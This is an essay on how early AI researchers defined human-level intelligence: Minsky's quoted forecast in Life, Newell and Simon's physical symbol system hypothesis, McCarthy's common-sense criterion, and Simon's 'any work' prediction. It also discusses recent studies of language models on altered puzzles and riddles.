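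The formula also leaves out abilities that people use without appearing to need intelligence, such as recognizing a telephone on a cluttered desk. Yet Minsky and Papert listed the automatic analysis of a desk top littered with books, pens and telephones among their goals, because existing vision systems worked well only on very simple objects with few shadows or reflections.

### The average human being in *Life* magazine

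In November 1970, the American magazine *Life* published a description of a machine that is much closer to a definition of human-level AI. In *Shaky, the first electronic person*, an article about Shakey, Darrach (1970) quoted Minsky as expecting "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. The machine would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. It would then start to educate itself, reach genius level within a few months, and have incalculable powers a few months after that.

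Minsky denied having said this, and Muehlhauser collected the evidence. McCorduck reported that Minsky wrote a long rebuttal, and Minsky called the quotation "made up" in a later interview. Bertram Raphael, one of Shakey's developers, complained that many of the article's direct quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. Darrach described watching the robot search an office corridor and push a ramp into place, but Raphael said the team had been changing computer systems and never demonstrated anything for Darrach. The article also contains errors, such as calling Turing "Ronald" and claiming that the robot could travel about the moon for months without guidance, when according to the historian Daniel Crevier it could barely get down a straight corridor.

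Minsky did make optimistic forecasts in his own name. In 1961 he said that machines might surpass us in general intelligence "within our lifetime", and in 1967 he wrote that the problem of creating AI would be substantially solved within a generation. But a generation is much longer than eight years, and the proposal in which Minsky and Papert compared programs unfavorably to a small child is dated only a month after the article. It is hard to believe that Minsky expected programs to progress from there to the level of an average adult by 1973, or even 1978. The quotation is poor evidence of his views, although we can't rule out that he said something like it in conversation.

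Darrach also reported that other researchers thought Minsky's timetable might be too hopeful, and that "give us 15 years" was a common remark. Respondents to a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, which Muehlhauser reproduces, were more cautious. Only 27 per cent expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, and 42 per cent thought it would take more than 50.

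Whoever composed it, the list of feats is an early task-list criterion for human-level AI. The Dartmouth proposers named faculties, such as forming abstractions, that we can only infer from what a machine does, while the *Life* list names tasks we can watch a machine do, such as greasing a car. The *Life* list also sets a level, the average human being, and requires a single machine to do everything on it. Two of the tasks, greasing a car and having a fight, need a body. Most people would not mention either if asked for things that require intelligence, so the list is broader than Minsky's 1968 formula.

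The list of five feats would still make a poor test. An average person in 1970 might never have greased a car and might have found Shakespeare very hard. Telling a joke could mean reciting one from a book or making up a good one to suit the company. Office politics takes months and depends on whether colleagues treat the machine as a rival. The five feats are also presumably only samples of what an average person can do, and engineers who knew the list in advance could build a machine that did nothing else. To test for general intelligence, an examiner would have to choose other everyday tasks and keep them secret until the test.

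Self-improvement was one of the abilities that researchers at Dartmouth hoped to program from the start. In the *Life* quotation, the machine begins to educate itself at great speed only after it becomes as capable as an average person. A machine that could do everything on the quotation's list but could not improve itself would be at human level by the magazine's standard, but would still miss one of the four Dartmouth aims.

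## Newell and Simon: general intelligent action

A program could satisfy Minsky's 1968 definition by doing just one thing that requires intelligence in people. In *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1975), Allen Newell and Herbert Simon set a much broader standard, behavior with the same scope as human intelligence, and made a claim about what kind of machine could meet it. The paper was their lecture for the Turing Award, computer science's best-known prize. They had worked together for about twenty years, first at the RAND Corporation and then at Carnegie-Mellon University.

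### The parts of a physical symbol system

For Newell and Simon, a symbol is a physical pattern, such as the state of a few memory cells in a computer. Symbols combine into expressions through some physical relation, such as being next to each other. A program might store the three-symbol expression AT SON HOME. A physical symbol system also has processes that create, modify, copy and destroy expressions. A modifying process could replace HOME with SCHOOL.

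An expression designates an object if the system can use the expression to affect the object or to behave in ways that depend on it. For example, the symbol SON designates a particular boy if the program's plans change when he moves. An expression can also designate a process, and the system interprets the expression when it carries out that process, as a computer does when it runs a line of code.

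Newell and Simon added five requirements:

- Any symbol can designate any expression.
- For every process the machine can perform, some expression designates it.
- The machine can create any expression and modify it in any way.
- Expressions last until something changes or deletes them.
- The machine can hold an essentially unlimited number of expressions.

Newell and Simon didn't think the system they described was exotic, since all general-purpose computers come close to it. But they thought designation had entered computing only in 1956, with list processing, in which an item in memory can be the address of another list. Colleagues kept asking them which list finally held the data, and found it strange that symbols led only to more symbol structures.

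### What "necessary" and "sufficient" mean

The physical symbol system hypothesis is that a physical symbol system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent ...". "Necessary" means that anything with general intelligence, including a person, will turn out on analysis to be a physical symbol system. A single generally intelligent thing that was not a physical symbol system would refute the claim of necessity.

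Newell and Simon use "sufficient" to mean that any large enough physical symbol system could be organized to show general intelligence. *Bridging Brains and Machines* (2025), a review of neuroscience and AI, omits the need for organization and summarizes the claim as saying that any large enough system would be sufficient. Under Newell and Simon's wording, an enormous payroll computer might never show general intelligence if no one reorganized it. The need for organization makes the sufficiency claim very hard to refute, because its defenders can blame any program's failure on how the program was organized.

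### General intelligent action

Newell and Simon defined general intelligent action as having the same scope as human action. "In any real situation", the system must be able to act in ways that suit its ends and adapt to the demands of its environment, "within some limits of speed and complexity".

Turing's machine only had to answer typed questions. A machine that met Newell and Simon's standard would also have to cope with a burst pipe or a missed train, if it had the means to act. The standard refers to the machine's ends, which play no part in the imitation game. It doesn't require the machine to resemble a person, so a machine that thought very differently from one could qualify. This avoids an objection to the imitation game that Turing himself found very strong, that such a machine could fail it.

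But nobody could use the definition as a test without adding to it. No examiner can try every real situation, and Newell and Simon did not say how many would be enough or who should choose them. "Appropriate" behavior could mean barely adequate or the best possible. The limits of speed and complexity are necessary, since people also fail when a problem is too complicated or leaves too little time, but the definition gives no figures for them. It also refers to the system's own ends, and a thermostat serves its single end well in almost any house. The requirement of human scope has to exclude the thermostat, and "scope" is the least exact word in the definition.

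Elsewhere in the lecture they said that we measure a system's intelligence by how well it achieves stated ends despite variations and difficulties in its task. That could be the start of an operational definition, and it resembles Minsky and Papert's idea that a general system keeps working when its problems change slightly.

### The evidence in 1975

Newell and Simon insisted that their hypothesis was empirical and could be false. As evidence of sufficiency, they pointed to scores of programs that played games, scheduled work or interpreted visual scenes. In ten or fifteen years, chess programs had improved from beginners' play to competing with serious amateurs. These programs were evidence that symbol systems could do many separate tasks that take intelligence, but much weaker evidence for *general* intelligence, because each did only a small part of what a person does.

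The evidence for necessity came from psychology. People thought aloud while solving problems, and researchers wrote programs that went through similar steps. But even a perfect symbolic model of human thought would not rule out intelligent systems that work differently.

Newell and Simon also cited the lack of any sufficiently specific rival theory. That was a reasonable point in 1975, but it could hold only until such a theory appeared.

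### Means-ends analysis: getting a child to nursery school

The General Problem Solver (GPS), which Newell and Simon wrote with Cliff Shaw in the late 1950s, was an early attempt to separate general problem-solving methods from knowledge of particular tasks. Its main method was means-ends analysis, in which the program compares the present situation with the goal, finds a difference, and looks for an action that reduces it. If it can't take that action yet, it sets a new goal of supplying whatever is missing.

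In Newell and Simon's own example, a father wants to take his son to nursery school:

1. The difference is one of distance. Driving reduces distance, but the car won't start.
2. The car needs a new battery. A repair shop could install one, but the shop doesn't know that he needs it.
3. The difficulty is now one of communication, and a telephone allows communication.

The father can make the call, so the reasoning stops there and he carries out the steps in reverse order. He phones the shop, the shop installs the battery, and he drives his son to school. Programmers who later wrote out the example in full added that he must look up the number and pay the shop.

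The payment exposes a weakness in simple programs that check off goals one at a time. Suppose the father also wants to have money for lunch. Such a program could confirm that he has money, check off that goal, spend all the money on the battery, and report success.

McCarthy credited Newell and Simon with making the first start, in 1954, on programming computers for general intelligence. But he thought they had been over-optimistic because their idea of what it required was "inadequate". In 1958 they had predicted a computer chess champion within ten years. GPS treated problem solving as transforming one expression into another, using a set of allowed transformations. In the nursery example, somebody had already decided that cars, batteries and telephones mattered. A real father might ask a neighbor for a lift or notice that it is Sunday, but the program can do neither unless someone has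 provided for it.

Newell and Simon partly conceded this in their lecture, saying that how a system creates its own suitable representation of a problem was "still very much on the frontier" of research. Because their definition requires appropriate behavior in any real situation, this unsolved problem was a large part of what they had set out to explain.

### One system for all the tasks

Newell had already complained that psychology was not adding up to an account of a whole mind. In *You Can't Play 20 Questions with Nature and Win*, Newell (1972) listed 59 phenomena that experimenters had studied and 24 either-or questions, such as whether the mind works on one thing at a time or several at once. He thought the experiments were excellent but never settled the questions. One reason was that a person can do the same task by very different methods, so a result always had another possible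 explanation.

Newell suggested three remedies. Psychologists could build models complete enough to carry out the experimental task, study one complex task such as chess in full, or build a single system that did all the small tasks. The single system would have to take in the instructions for each task as well as perform it, which excludes a collection of specialist programs with a person choosing among them. As an alternative, Newell suggested a single program that could take a standard intelligence test.

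According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Allen Newell* (2024), Newell increasingly worked on the limitations that kept his early programs from becoming a general theory of mind. In his last decade he did this through Soar, a system that grew out of GPS. In 1980 and 1990 he published two overlapping lists of criteria that any account of the human mind should meet. The psychologists John Anderson and Christian Lebiere reduced them to twelve in 2003 and called the result the Newell test. They used it to grade classical connectionism, which models thought with networks of simple units, and their own theory, ACT-R, which has both symbolic and non-symbolic parts.

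| Criterion | Connectionism | ACT-R |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible behavior | Mixed | Better |
| Human speed | Worse | Best |
| Useful behavior in the real world | Better | Better |
| Vast knowledge | Worse | Mixed |
| Coping with errors and the unexpected | Mixed | Better |
| Combining different kinds of knowledge | Worse | Mixed |
| Natural language | Better | Worse |
| Self-awareness | Worse | Worse |
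| Learning | Better | Better |
| Development, as in a child | Better | Worse |
| An origin in evolution | Worst | Worst |
| Realization in a brain | Best | Worse |

The first nine criteria are a plausible breakdown of general intelligent action, and are more specific than the 1975 definition. The last three concern how the human mind arose and what it is made of, so a machine could match people without meeting those criteria. The grades are only relative, so a theory could be graded "better" at language and still be far below a child. *Poppering the Newell Test* (2003) criticized the test for stressing what a theory should cover instead of trying to exclude false predictions.

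### Dreyfus, Brooks and Nilsson

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus denied that human skill consists of applying rules to symbols. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he argued that people usually respond to a situation directly, without first breaking it down into facts. He and his brother Stuart later argued that beginners follow rules, while experts simply see what to do. They had the chess master Julio Kaplan play at five seconds a move while adding numbers read aloud to him about once a second. Kaplan more than held his own against a slightly weaker master.

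This suggests that Kaplan was not consciously working through his moves, but Newell and Simon had never said that symbol processing must be conscious. In his 1972 paper, Newell considered a symbolic explanation, in which a master remembers a great many patterns of pieces and associates an action with each. He admitted that this would not be evidence until someone built such a program and saw whether it played well. Dreyfus's objection looks stronger now, because neural networks have since learned, from examples, skills for which nobody could write adequate rules.

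The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990) that a machine could keep checking the world with its sensors instead of maintaining a symbolic description of it. His robots moved around successfully this way, which was evidence that simple behavior doesn't need symbols. But Newell and Simon's hypothesis is about general intelligence, which his robots did not have.

In 2007 Nilsson defended the hypothesis against several criticisms, including that its symbols have no connection to the world. He replied that Newell and Simon's definition includes this connection, since an expression designates an object only if the system can affect the object or respond to it. Nilsson (2008), in *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*, also answered critics who say that the brain is not a computer. He compared levels of description for computers, from programs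 down to transistor currents, with those for brains, from goals down to neurons; a computer described only by its currents wouldn't look much like a symbol system either.

*What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) repeats the grounding objection, using the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad's example of a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in other Chinese words. Nilsson's reply works for a robot that can find and replace a battery, but it is less convincing for a program that only relates the word "battery" to other words.

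### Do language models refute the hypothesis?

Newell and Simon could not find a rival to symbol systems in 1975, but connectionism matured into one in the following decade. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026) describes how connectionism developed in the 1980s and became the basis of today's language models, although many had thought that language required symbolic models. In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn objected that anyone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John". A symbol system explains this easily because it builds both sentences from the same parts, while nothing about a neural network guarantees it. The objection seriously challenges networks as an explanation of human thought. It is a weaker defense of the claim that general intelligence requires a symbol system, since a network could learn to understand both sentences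 even if nothing guaranteed that it would.

*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts Soar, which stores symbols explicitly, with language models, which represent information as vectors (long lists of numbers). Yet even GPT-3, an early language model, could solve school mathematics problems by writing out steps that resemble human symbolic reasoning.

Whether this refutes the hypothesis depends on what counts as a symbol. If any signal in a computer counts, language models fit the hypothesis. But the hypothesis then asserts only that intelligence can be digitized, as the encyclopedia article *Physical symbol system* explains. David Touretzky and Dean Pomerleau remarked that sufficiency would then be a given "unless one is a dualist or some other sort of mystic". In his slides, Nilsson comes close to this reading by explaining "physical symbol system" as "a computer". Newell and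 Simon, however, wrote that their hypothesis went far beyond the idea that a universal computer can carry out any computation, because it specified the architecture of an intelligent machine.

Their stricter definition fits some parts of the system better than others. The text that a model writes and rereads consists of expressions, which last until something deletes them. If the model writes a program and a computer runs it, the system is interpreting an expression. A model with outside storage and the ability to run programs therefore comes close to being a physical symbol system. The vectors inside the model fit much less well, since they have no obvious parts that work as separate symbols. If most of the intelligence comes from the vectors, a generally intelligent language model would count against the necessity claim as Newell and Simon meant it. It would still support the sufficiency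 claim, because the network runs on a general-purpose computer that someone has organized to behave intelligently.

Deng and Li (2025) argue in *How Large Language Models Need Symbolism* that language models still need symbols designed by people where data are scarce. Their example is AlphaGeometry, which reached gold-medal level on International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Its language model, trained on a symbolic language for geometric constructions, suggested constructions to a program that deduced their consequences by rule. This is good evidence that explicit symbols help with geometry when examples are scarce, but Newell and Simon's necessity claim would require that no system could reach general intelligence without them.

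## McCarthy: common sense as the mark of human level

McCarthy thought that programs like GPS left the hardest part of a problem to people, who decided beforehand which facts mattered. He had been working on an alternative since the 1950s. In *Programs with Common Sense* (1959), he observed that researchers were programming computers to solve problems that require great intelligence in people, but that no program could yet do certain simple kinds of verbal reasoning that almost anyone can do.

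### The Advice Taker

McCarthy proposed a program called the Advice Taker, which people could improve just by telling it things. Programmers mostly give a computer commands, and they have to know how a program works before they can change it. McCarthy wanted to instruct a machine the way we instruct a person, mostly by describing the situation and saying what we want, and have it work out the rest. He defined a program as having common sense if it automatically deduces "a sufficiently wide class of immediate consequences" of what people tell it and what it already knows.

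McCarthy did not say how wide a class of consequences a program must deduce to have common sense. Deducing as many as possible would not work, because a program would take too long to apply its rules to everything it knew.

McCarthy ultimately wanted a program that learned from experience as effectively as people do. Arthur Samuel's checkers program could already learn how much weight to give different features of a position, but it could not discover abstract principles of strategy. McCarthy argued that a program can learn something only if it can also be told it, so he started with the problem of how to tell a program things.

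In his example, McCarthy is at his desk at home and wants to get to the airport. He wrote out 17 premises. Some are particular facts, such as that the car is at home and that home and the airport are in the same county. Others are rules. A person can walk anywhere within a walkable place, such as a home, and can drive anywhere within a drivable place, such as a county, once he is at his car. The program would then reason roughly as follows:

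1. The desk and the car are both at home, so I can walk from the desk to the car.
2. If I do, I will be at the car.
3. Once I am at the car, I can drive from home to the airport.
4. If I do, I will be at the airport.
5. Walking and then driving will therefore get me to the airport.
6. I want to be at the airport, so I should start by walking to the car.

The last conclusion is a command, do(go(desk, car, walking)), which the program would execute. To collect the premises, it would look for facts filed under the goal of being at the airport, then under the more general goal of getting somewhere, and then under wanting anything. McCarthy had not settled the details of this search or started programming.

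In the *Discussion of the Paper* at the original meeting, the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel said that the paper belonged in a "Journal of Half-Baked Ideas". He pointed out that it might be cheaper to take a taxi, and that the right choice depended on the time, the distance and the speed of the car. His main objection was that a machine with millions of facts in memory would still have to pick out the few it needed. He did not believe that any program could take an arbitrary problem and divide all the facts in the universe into relevant and irrelevant ones, though he added that people often have trouble with this too.

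McCarthy replied that he had offered the example as a way to think about the kinds of reasoning involved, not as a practical problem. He had deliberately left out the premise that one can drive from his home to the airport. Including it would have been cheating, because nobody remembers a separate fact like that for every pair of places (a county with a thousand places has about half a million pairs). He agreed that real problems would need a more complex model, but he thought the simple one already contained the conceptual difficulties, and that adding complexity would be easy after solving them.

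Bar-Hillel correctly identified the difficulty. Almost forty years later, McCarthy admitted that neither he nor anyone else had managed even to begin giving a program advice, in the form of statements, about how to search. By then he had made Bar-Hillel's question about relevance central to his account of human-level AI.

### When nobody has chosen the facts

In *From Here to Human-Level AI*, McCarthy held that the key to human-level AI is making systems that "operate successfully in the common sense informatic situation". This is his name for the situation people are ordinarily in, where they know only some of the facts, can't fully predict the effects of their actions, and have no list of what might turn out to matter.

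McCarthy contrasted this with a bounded informatic situation, in which someone has already decided what to take into account. For example, an astronomer who calculates a comet's path from Newton's law of gravitation leaves out the gas escaping from the comet. If the gas turns out to matter, a person has to make a new theory. McCarthy thought that almost all, and perhaps all, experimental work in AI had been bounded in this way.

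McCarthy's best illustration is an exam question that asks how to find the height of a building with a barometer. The intended answer is to compare the air pressure at the top and bottom, since the mercury falls about one millimeter for every 11 meters of height. He listed six other answers. A student could drop the barometer from the roof and time its fall, or compare its shadow with the building's. The student could also rappel down the wall using the barometer as a measuring rod, lower it on a string and measure the string, or offer it to the janitor in exchange for the height. The last option is to ignore the barometer, count the stories and multiply by ten feet.

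A teacher who grades these answers needs to know about gravity and shadows, and also what a janitor might accept as a gift. No one could write down all the relevant knowledge in advance, because another student may think of a seventh method. Even the answers that use physics depend on common sense. The law of falling bodies gives the height only if the building has a roof from which someone can drop an object straight to the ground.

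### Conclusions that new facts can overturn

In ordinary mathematical logic, adding a premise never removes a conclusion. Everyday reasoning is nonmonotonic, meaning that a new fact can make us withdraw a reasonable conclusion. If we hear about a bird, we assume it can fly, but we change our minds when we learn that it is a penguin.

In *Missionaries and Cannibals*, part of a 1980 paper, McCarthy showed why a program needs this kind of reasoning even for a puzzle. Three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a boat that holds two. The cannibals will eat the missionaries if they outnumber them on either bank. McCarthy imagined giving the puzzle to a dunce, who suggests crossing by a bridge upstream. When you object that the puzzle mentions no bridge, he answers that it doesn't rule one out. If you exclude bridges, he proposes a helicopter. If you tell him the solution, he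 objects that the boat might leak or a sea monster might swallow it.

Because no list of exclusions would ever be long enough, McCarthy proposed circumscription, a formal rule for assuming that there are no more objects or obstacles of certain kinds than the known facts require. Suppose things in general don't fly, birds are an exception, and penguins are an exception among birds. If we assume no further exceptions, the things that fly are exactly the birds that are not penguins. Someone can later change this conclusion by adding a sentence about ostriches, without changing the other sentences.

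Some people suggested using probabilities instead, since a bridge is unlikely. McCarthy replied that we think of the normal case before sea monsters even occur to us, so we need a way to reach the normal case that does not depend on their probability.

Common sense also uses approximate concepts, which have no exact boundaries. McCarthy's examples were Mount Everest and the welfare of a chicken. Feeding a chicken helps it and wringing its neck harms it, but McCarthy thought that no investigation of chickens would settle whether one is better off living in comfort until it is slaughtered or escaping and risking hunger and foxes. A program therefore has to be able to conclude that killing the chicken lowers its welfare without an exact measure of welfare.

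### An oar on each bank

People can also add to a problem without starting again. McCarthy called this ability elaboration tolerance and studied it in *Elaboration Tolerance* (2003), using about twenty variations on the missionaries and cannibals puzzle.

The usual way to program the original puzzle describes each position by three digits, which count the missionaries, cannibals and boats on the starting bank. The start is 331 and the goal is 000. One solution takes eleven crossings:

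331 → 310 → 321 → 300 → 311 → 110 → 221 → 020 → 031 → 010 → 021 → 000

In the first crossing, two cannibals take the boat and leave three missionaries and one cannibal behind. There are only 32 possible combinations of digits, and McCarthy considered a program to search them an elementary student exercise. A programmer could also cheat by writing a program that only prints the answer. To rule out cheating, McCarthy demanded one program that could solve a set of variations using general knowledge of things like rivers and boats.

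In one variation, there is an oar on each bank. One person can row with one oar, but carrying two people takes both. A person soon sees that somebody must fetch the second oar. A missionary can't go, because he would leave two missionaries with three cannibals. A cannibal therefore rows across alone, picks up the other oar and rows back. Everyone is then on the starting bank with both oars, so the old solution works from there, for a total of thirteen crossings.

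The three digits cannot represent oars. To add them, a programmer would have to redesign the description of every position, which McCarthy compared to education by brain surgery. In a logical version, he could add one sentence to the effect that a crossing fails if the boat has more people in it than oars. But he found even this sentence a bit ad hoc, because it might not work after a further change, such as a boat that holds three. He admitted that he had not achieved his goal of a formal language as tolerant of elaborations as English is for people with ordinary background knowledge.

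A person can understand a variation of a problem without being able to solve it. McCarthy originally wrote that with a boat for three, four missionaries and four cannibals could cross but five of each could not. Joohyung Lee showed that five of each can. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) reports the same limit of five pairs for a closely related puzzle about actors and their agents. McCarthy claimed only that people agree on what the changed problem is and on whether a proposed solution works.

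### What was still missing

McCarthy listed several problems that lay between AI and human level:

- Programs needed common-sense knowledge of the world, especially of what actions and other events do.
- They needed languages able to express what a person or robot can actually find out.
- They needed elaboration tolerance and better nonmonotonic reasoning.
- They had to reason about the context they were working in, and step outside it when necessary.
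- They needed some introspection, for example to judge how well they were using their thinking time.
- They needed a uniform way to reason about actions without listing every precondition. Airline passengers have to wear clothes, but no travel agent mentions it.

McCarthy thought the largest gap in quality between people and computers was in heuristics, the rules of thumb that guide a search. Computers' enormous speed often disguised this gap.

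In slides for a talk, McCarthy (2004) added that a human-level agent must not depend on a person to revise its concepts when it meets new problems. He expected reaching human level to require fundamental new ideas, and his forecast was "Maybe 5 years. Maybe 500 years."

He also complained that slow progress had led many researchers to redefine AI so that people did part of the work. McCarthy (1998), in *From Where AI Is Now to Human-Level AI*, warned that taking such redefinitions seriously held back progress, especially by students. MYCIN, a medical program from 1974, is an example. It diagnosed blood infections better than medical students or practicing doctors, as long as its users respected its limits. It had concepts for bacteria, symptoms and treatments, but none for patients, hospitals or death, so its users had to supply the common sense. MYCIN could still be useful, but McCarthy's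 complaint applies to anyone who treats a collection of such programs as human-level AI while people still decide what is relevant.

### Testing the criterion with altered puzzles

McCarthy's criterion specifies a condition that a machine must cope with, but not how well it must cope. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, McCarthy (2007) described AI's ultimate aim as programs that achieve goals in the world "as well as humans", but he didn't say which humans or how often a program may fail.

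McCarthy did not use the Turing test to fill the gap. He called it one-sided because he thought a machine that passed should certainly count as intelligent, but, like Turing, he thought an intelligent machine might fail. This is more generous than his 1956 objection that a machine could pass by looking up its replies. But his test had a knowledgeable observer, whereas Turing's had an average interrogator, and McCarthy warned that some people are easily led to believe that a rather dumb program is intelligent.

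Elaboration tolerance suggests a more direct test, much like the one that follows from Minsky and Papert's idea of generality. Several recent studies have given language models slightly altered versions of familiar problems.

*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes famous puzzles that researchers altered to be trivial. Even models that reason at length before answering gave the original puzzle's solution about a fifth of the time. Models did better when the researchers moved the same easy problem to a new setting, which suggests that they could do the reasoning but the famous wording misled them. In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) gave eleven models 149 variations of 25 well-known logic puzzles. The models were almost perfect on the originals but did significantly worse than people on the variations.

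*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) provides the most informative comparison with people. It pairs 30 riddles with altered versions that have no trick. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday. The answer is that Friday is his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, and the answer is that Monday comes three days after Friday. Nine models answered all 60 questions ten times each, and 100 adults answered six questions each.

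| | Genuine riddles | Altered riddles | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% | 67.9% |
| 100 people | 50.5% | 80.5% | 65.8% |

The models' overall scores are nearly equal to people's, but an examiner who saw only those scores might miss how the models failed. About nine in ten of their errors on altered riddles came from looking for a trick that wasn't there. Memory seems to be part of the cause. The better the models could recite a riddle from its opening words, the more likely they were to solve it and the less likely to solve its altered version.

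In McCarthy's terms, these are failures of nonmonotonic reasoning. In a riddle about a cowboy and a Friday, it is reasonable to suspect that Friday is a horse, but the solver should drop the idea on reading "Monday." The people in the study mostly took the question as written, though they had the same excuse as the models for not doing so, since someone who garbles a famous riddle may well have meant the original.

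All nine models answered without extended reasoning, which probably lowered their scores. *GIM* (2026) includes a river puzzle that four leading models attempted at their highest reasoning settings. A traveler who weighs 60 kg has a raft that holds 70 kg, a wolf and a goat of 10 kg each, and a cabbage and a dove of 1 kg each. The usual rules about who eats what apply, but holding the dove provides 5 kg of lift. The traveler can therefore take the wolf, the cabbage and the dove together, at an effective 67 kg, and then return for the goat, which makes three crossings instead of the traditional puzzle's seven. The four models averaged 0.796 out of 1, with partial credit. One puzzle can't show how much the extra reasoning helped.

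### Common sense without logic

McCarthy preferred logic, but his criterion does not require it. In 2004 he said that his requirements applied equally to neural nets, and that a learning system might reach human-level performance without giving us an understanding of how to represent what it knew.

Language models already do much of what McCarthy wanted from the Advice Taker. A user can tell one in plain English that the boat needs two oars, and nobody has to reprogram it. In *The Logical Road to Human Level AI*, McCarthy (2005) complained that no program could learn any branch of science from textbooks on the Web. Language models have learned a great deal of science from text, but they train on vast numbers of documents, which is very different from a student working through one book.

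The riddle results do not rule out learning common sense from text. The best model in the study, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 91 per cent overall. Even if it solved every genuine riddle, it must have solved at least about 82 per cent of the altered ones, slightly more than people did. The other eight models kept looking for tricks in more than a third of the altered riddles. All nine models are older than GPT-6 Astra, so the average may already be out of date.

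But a perfect score on altered riddles would still not meet McCarthy's criterion. He pointed out that someone solving a puzzle can assume that nothing unmentioned matters. Someone who met six real travelers at a real river could only guess that there was no bridge, and should check. These studies put the relevant facts in the question, so they tested whether a model uses a new fact it is given. They did not test whether the model would look for the fact itself, which is the part of the problem that Bar-Hillel thought no program could solve.

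## Simon: any work a man can do

McCarthy judged a machine by the conditions it could cope with, while Herbert Simon judged it by the work it could do. Simon, who studied how organizations make decisions as well as how to program computers, wrote that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". This statement contains a much broader definition of human-level AI than Turing's or Minsky's, though people mostly quote it as a forecast that failed.

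### One sentence, two dates

Writers usually date the sentence to 1965, when Simon published *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*, as RealClearHistory's *Computers Don't Give a Damn* (2020) does. Muehlhauser dates it to 1960 and cites Simon's 50-page book *The New Science of Management Decision*. The two dates are compatible because the 1965 book reprints the 1960 book as its third part, under its old title. Simon kept the same "twenty years" in the reprint, so the deadline was either 1980 or 1985.

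Another essay in the 1965 book, on whether machines would manage the corporation, also dates from 1960. In it, Simon similarly predicted that in "much less than twenty-five years" we would have the technical capability to substitute machines for "any and all human functions in organizations" (quoted in Langlois, 2002, *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*). It is therefore fair to judge the forecast by what machines could do in 1985.

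### What the standard includes

"Any work" includes manual work, so a machine that could only type would not meet the standard. Simon knew that this made the standard harder to meet. In the corporation essay he wrote that it would be surprising if machines did not duplicate the brain's problem-solving within a decade, but that we were "much further from replacing the eyes, the hands, and the legs".

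The level of ability required depends on what "a man" means. The phrase could mean an ordinary man, but the more natural reading requires machines to match specialists in every trade, since surgery is also work that a man can do. Simon didn't say how well machines had to do the work, but he held the quality of decisions constant when he compared computers with executives, which suggests that doing the job badly would not count.

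Simon wrote "machines", in the plural, so a collection of specialized machines could meet his standard. One machine could keep the accounts and another could dig the ditches, with neither able to do the other's job. Newell later demanded a single system that performs all the tasks, which is stricter in this respect.

Simon's standard also concerns what machines can do, whether or not employers use them. If every office had still employed typists in 1985, that alone would not have proved Simon wrong, because machines that could type might have cost too much. Employment statistics therefore can't show whether he was right. Someone would have to try machines at one job after another, much as Nilsson proposed in 2005.

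### Why people would still have jobs

Simon's famous sentence comes from a paragraph, reprinted by Muehlhauser, in which he predicted the occupations people would have twenty years later. He wrote that machines would be technologically able to do any work, but that people would keep their greatest comparative advantage in jobs in rough surroundings, such as operating earth-moving equipment, and in some problem solving and face-to-face services. People would spend less time on an organization's daily work and more on maintaining the system that did it.

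Comparative advantage is the principle that a group produces more when each member does the tasks it is *relatively* better at, even if one member is better at all of them. Simon imagined a computer that was a thousand times faster than a bookkeeper at arithmetic but only a hundred times faster than a stenographer at taking dictation. Suppose a person can do one page of arithmetic or dictation per hour, and an office with one computer and 100 people needs 100 pages of dictation every hour.

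| Who takes dictation | Who keeps the accounts | Pages of dictation | Pages of accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The computer | 100 people | 100 | 100 |
| 100 people | The computer | 100 | 1,000 |

The computer is far better at both tasks, but the office gets ten times as many accounts by leaving dictation to people. Simon expected such offices to employ relatively fewer bookkeepers and more stenographers. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Principle of Comparative Advantage* credits the principle to Simon's book but describes it as using people for tasks "which can only be done by people". That is a different idea, since the computer in the example can do both tasks.

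Muehlhauser thinks the context makes it less clear that Simon was predicting anything like human-level AI, because people would keep a comparative advantage in many areas. But people can have a comparative advantage even over machines that outperform them at everything, so the context doesn't weaken Simon's claim about capability. It does show that he wasn't predicting mass unemployment. One of his categories is harder to reconcile with "any work", because no machine, however capable, can provide a service whose point is face-to-face *human* contact.

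The economic part of the forecast has proved more accurate than the technical part. Teaching notes from MIT OpenCourseWare call the corporation essay remarkably prescient about occupations and a little too optimistic about what computers would soon do. Langlois also thinks its predictions have held up remarkably well. But their accuracy is not evidence that machines became as capable as Simon expected, because people would also have kept the jobs he listed if machines couldn't do them.

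### Heilbroner's objection

Simon called himself a technical radical and an economic conservative, according to Gray's (1970) review of the book in *The Michigan Daily*. The economist Robert Heilbroner attacked the economic conservatism in a 1966 review. Simon had projected that average family income would reach $28,000 early in the twenty-first century. Heilbroner extended the projection to $112,000 by 2045 and $224,000 a century ahead, in a passage reproduced on the blog A Technology Job Is No Excuse. He thought people would stop wanting more long before then, "unless the economy is to become a collective vomitorium". He also warned that machines were gradually making human labor redundant, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Automation Anxiety* (2013).

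Simon replied in a letter to The New York Review of Books that people could surely think of ways to spend $112,000 "without vomiting". He pointed out that unemployment was below 4 per cent and falling after half a century of rapid technological progress, and concluded that economic institutions, not technology, determine the level of employment. In *The Automation Bogy*, published in Dissent, he teased his critics for imagining that people would be overfed and also too short of work to buy food.

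The two fears in the joke are compatible if the income goes to the owners of the machines. Simon's evidence was also weaker than he suggested, because it came from decades in which machines could do only some human work, and he was forecasting that they would soon be able to do all of it.

Comparative advantage does not fill this gap, because people can keep it and still earn too little to live on. In the office example, an hour of a stenographer's work saves a hundredth of an hour of computer time. If the office can rent as much computer time as it likes for $50 an hour, it has no reason to pay the stenographer more than 50 cents an hour.

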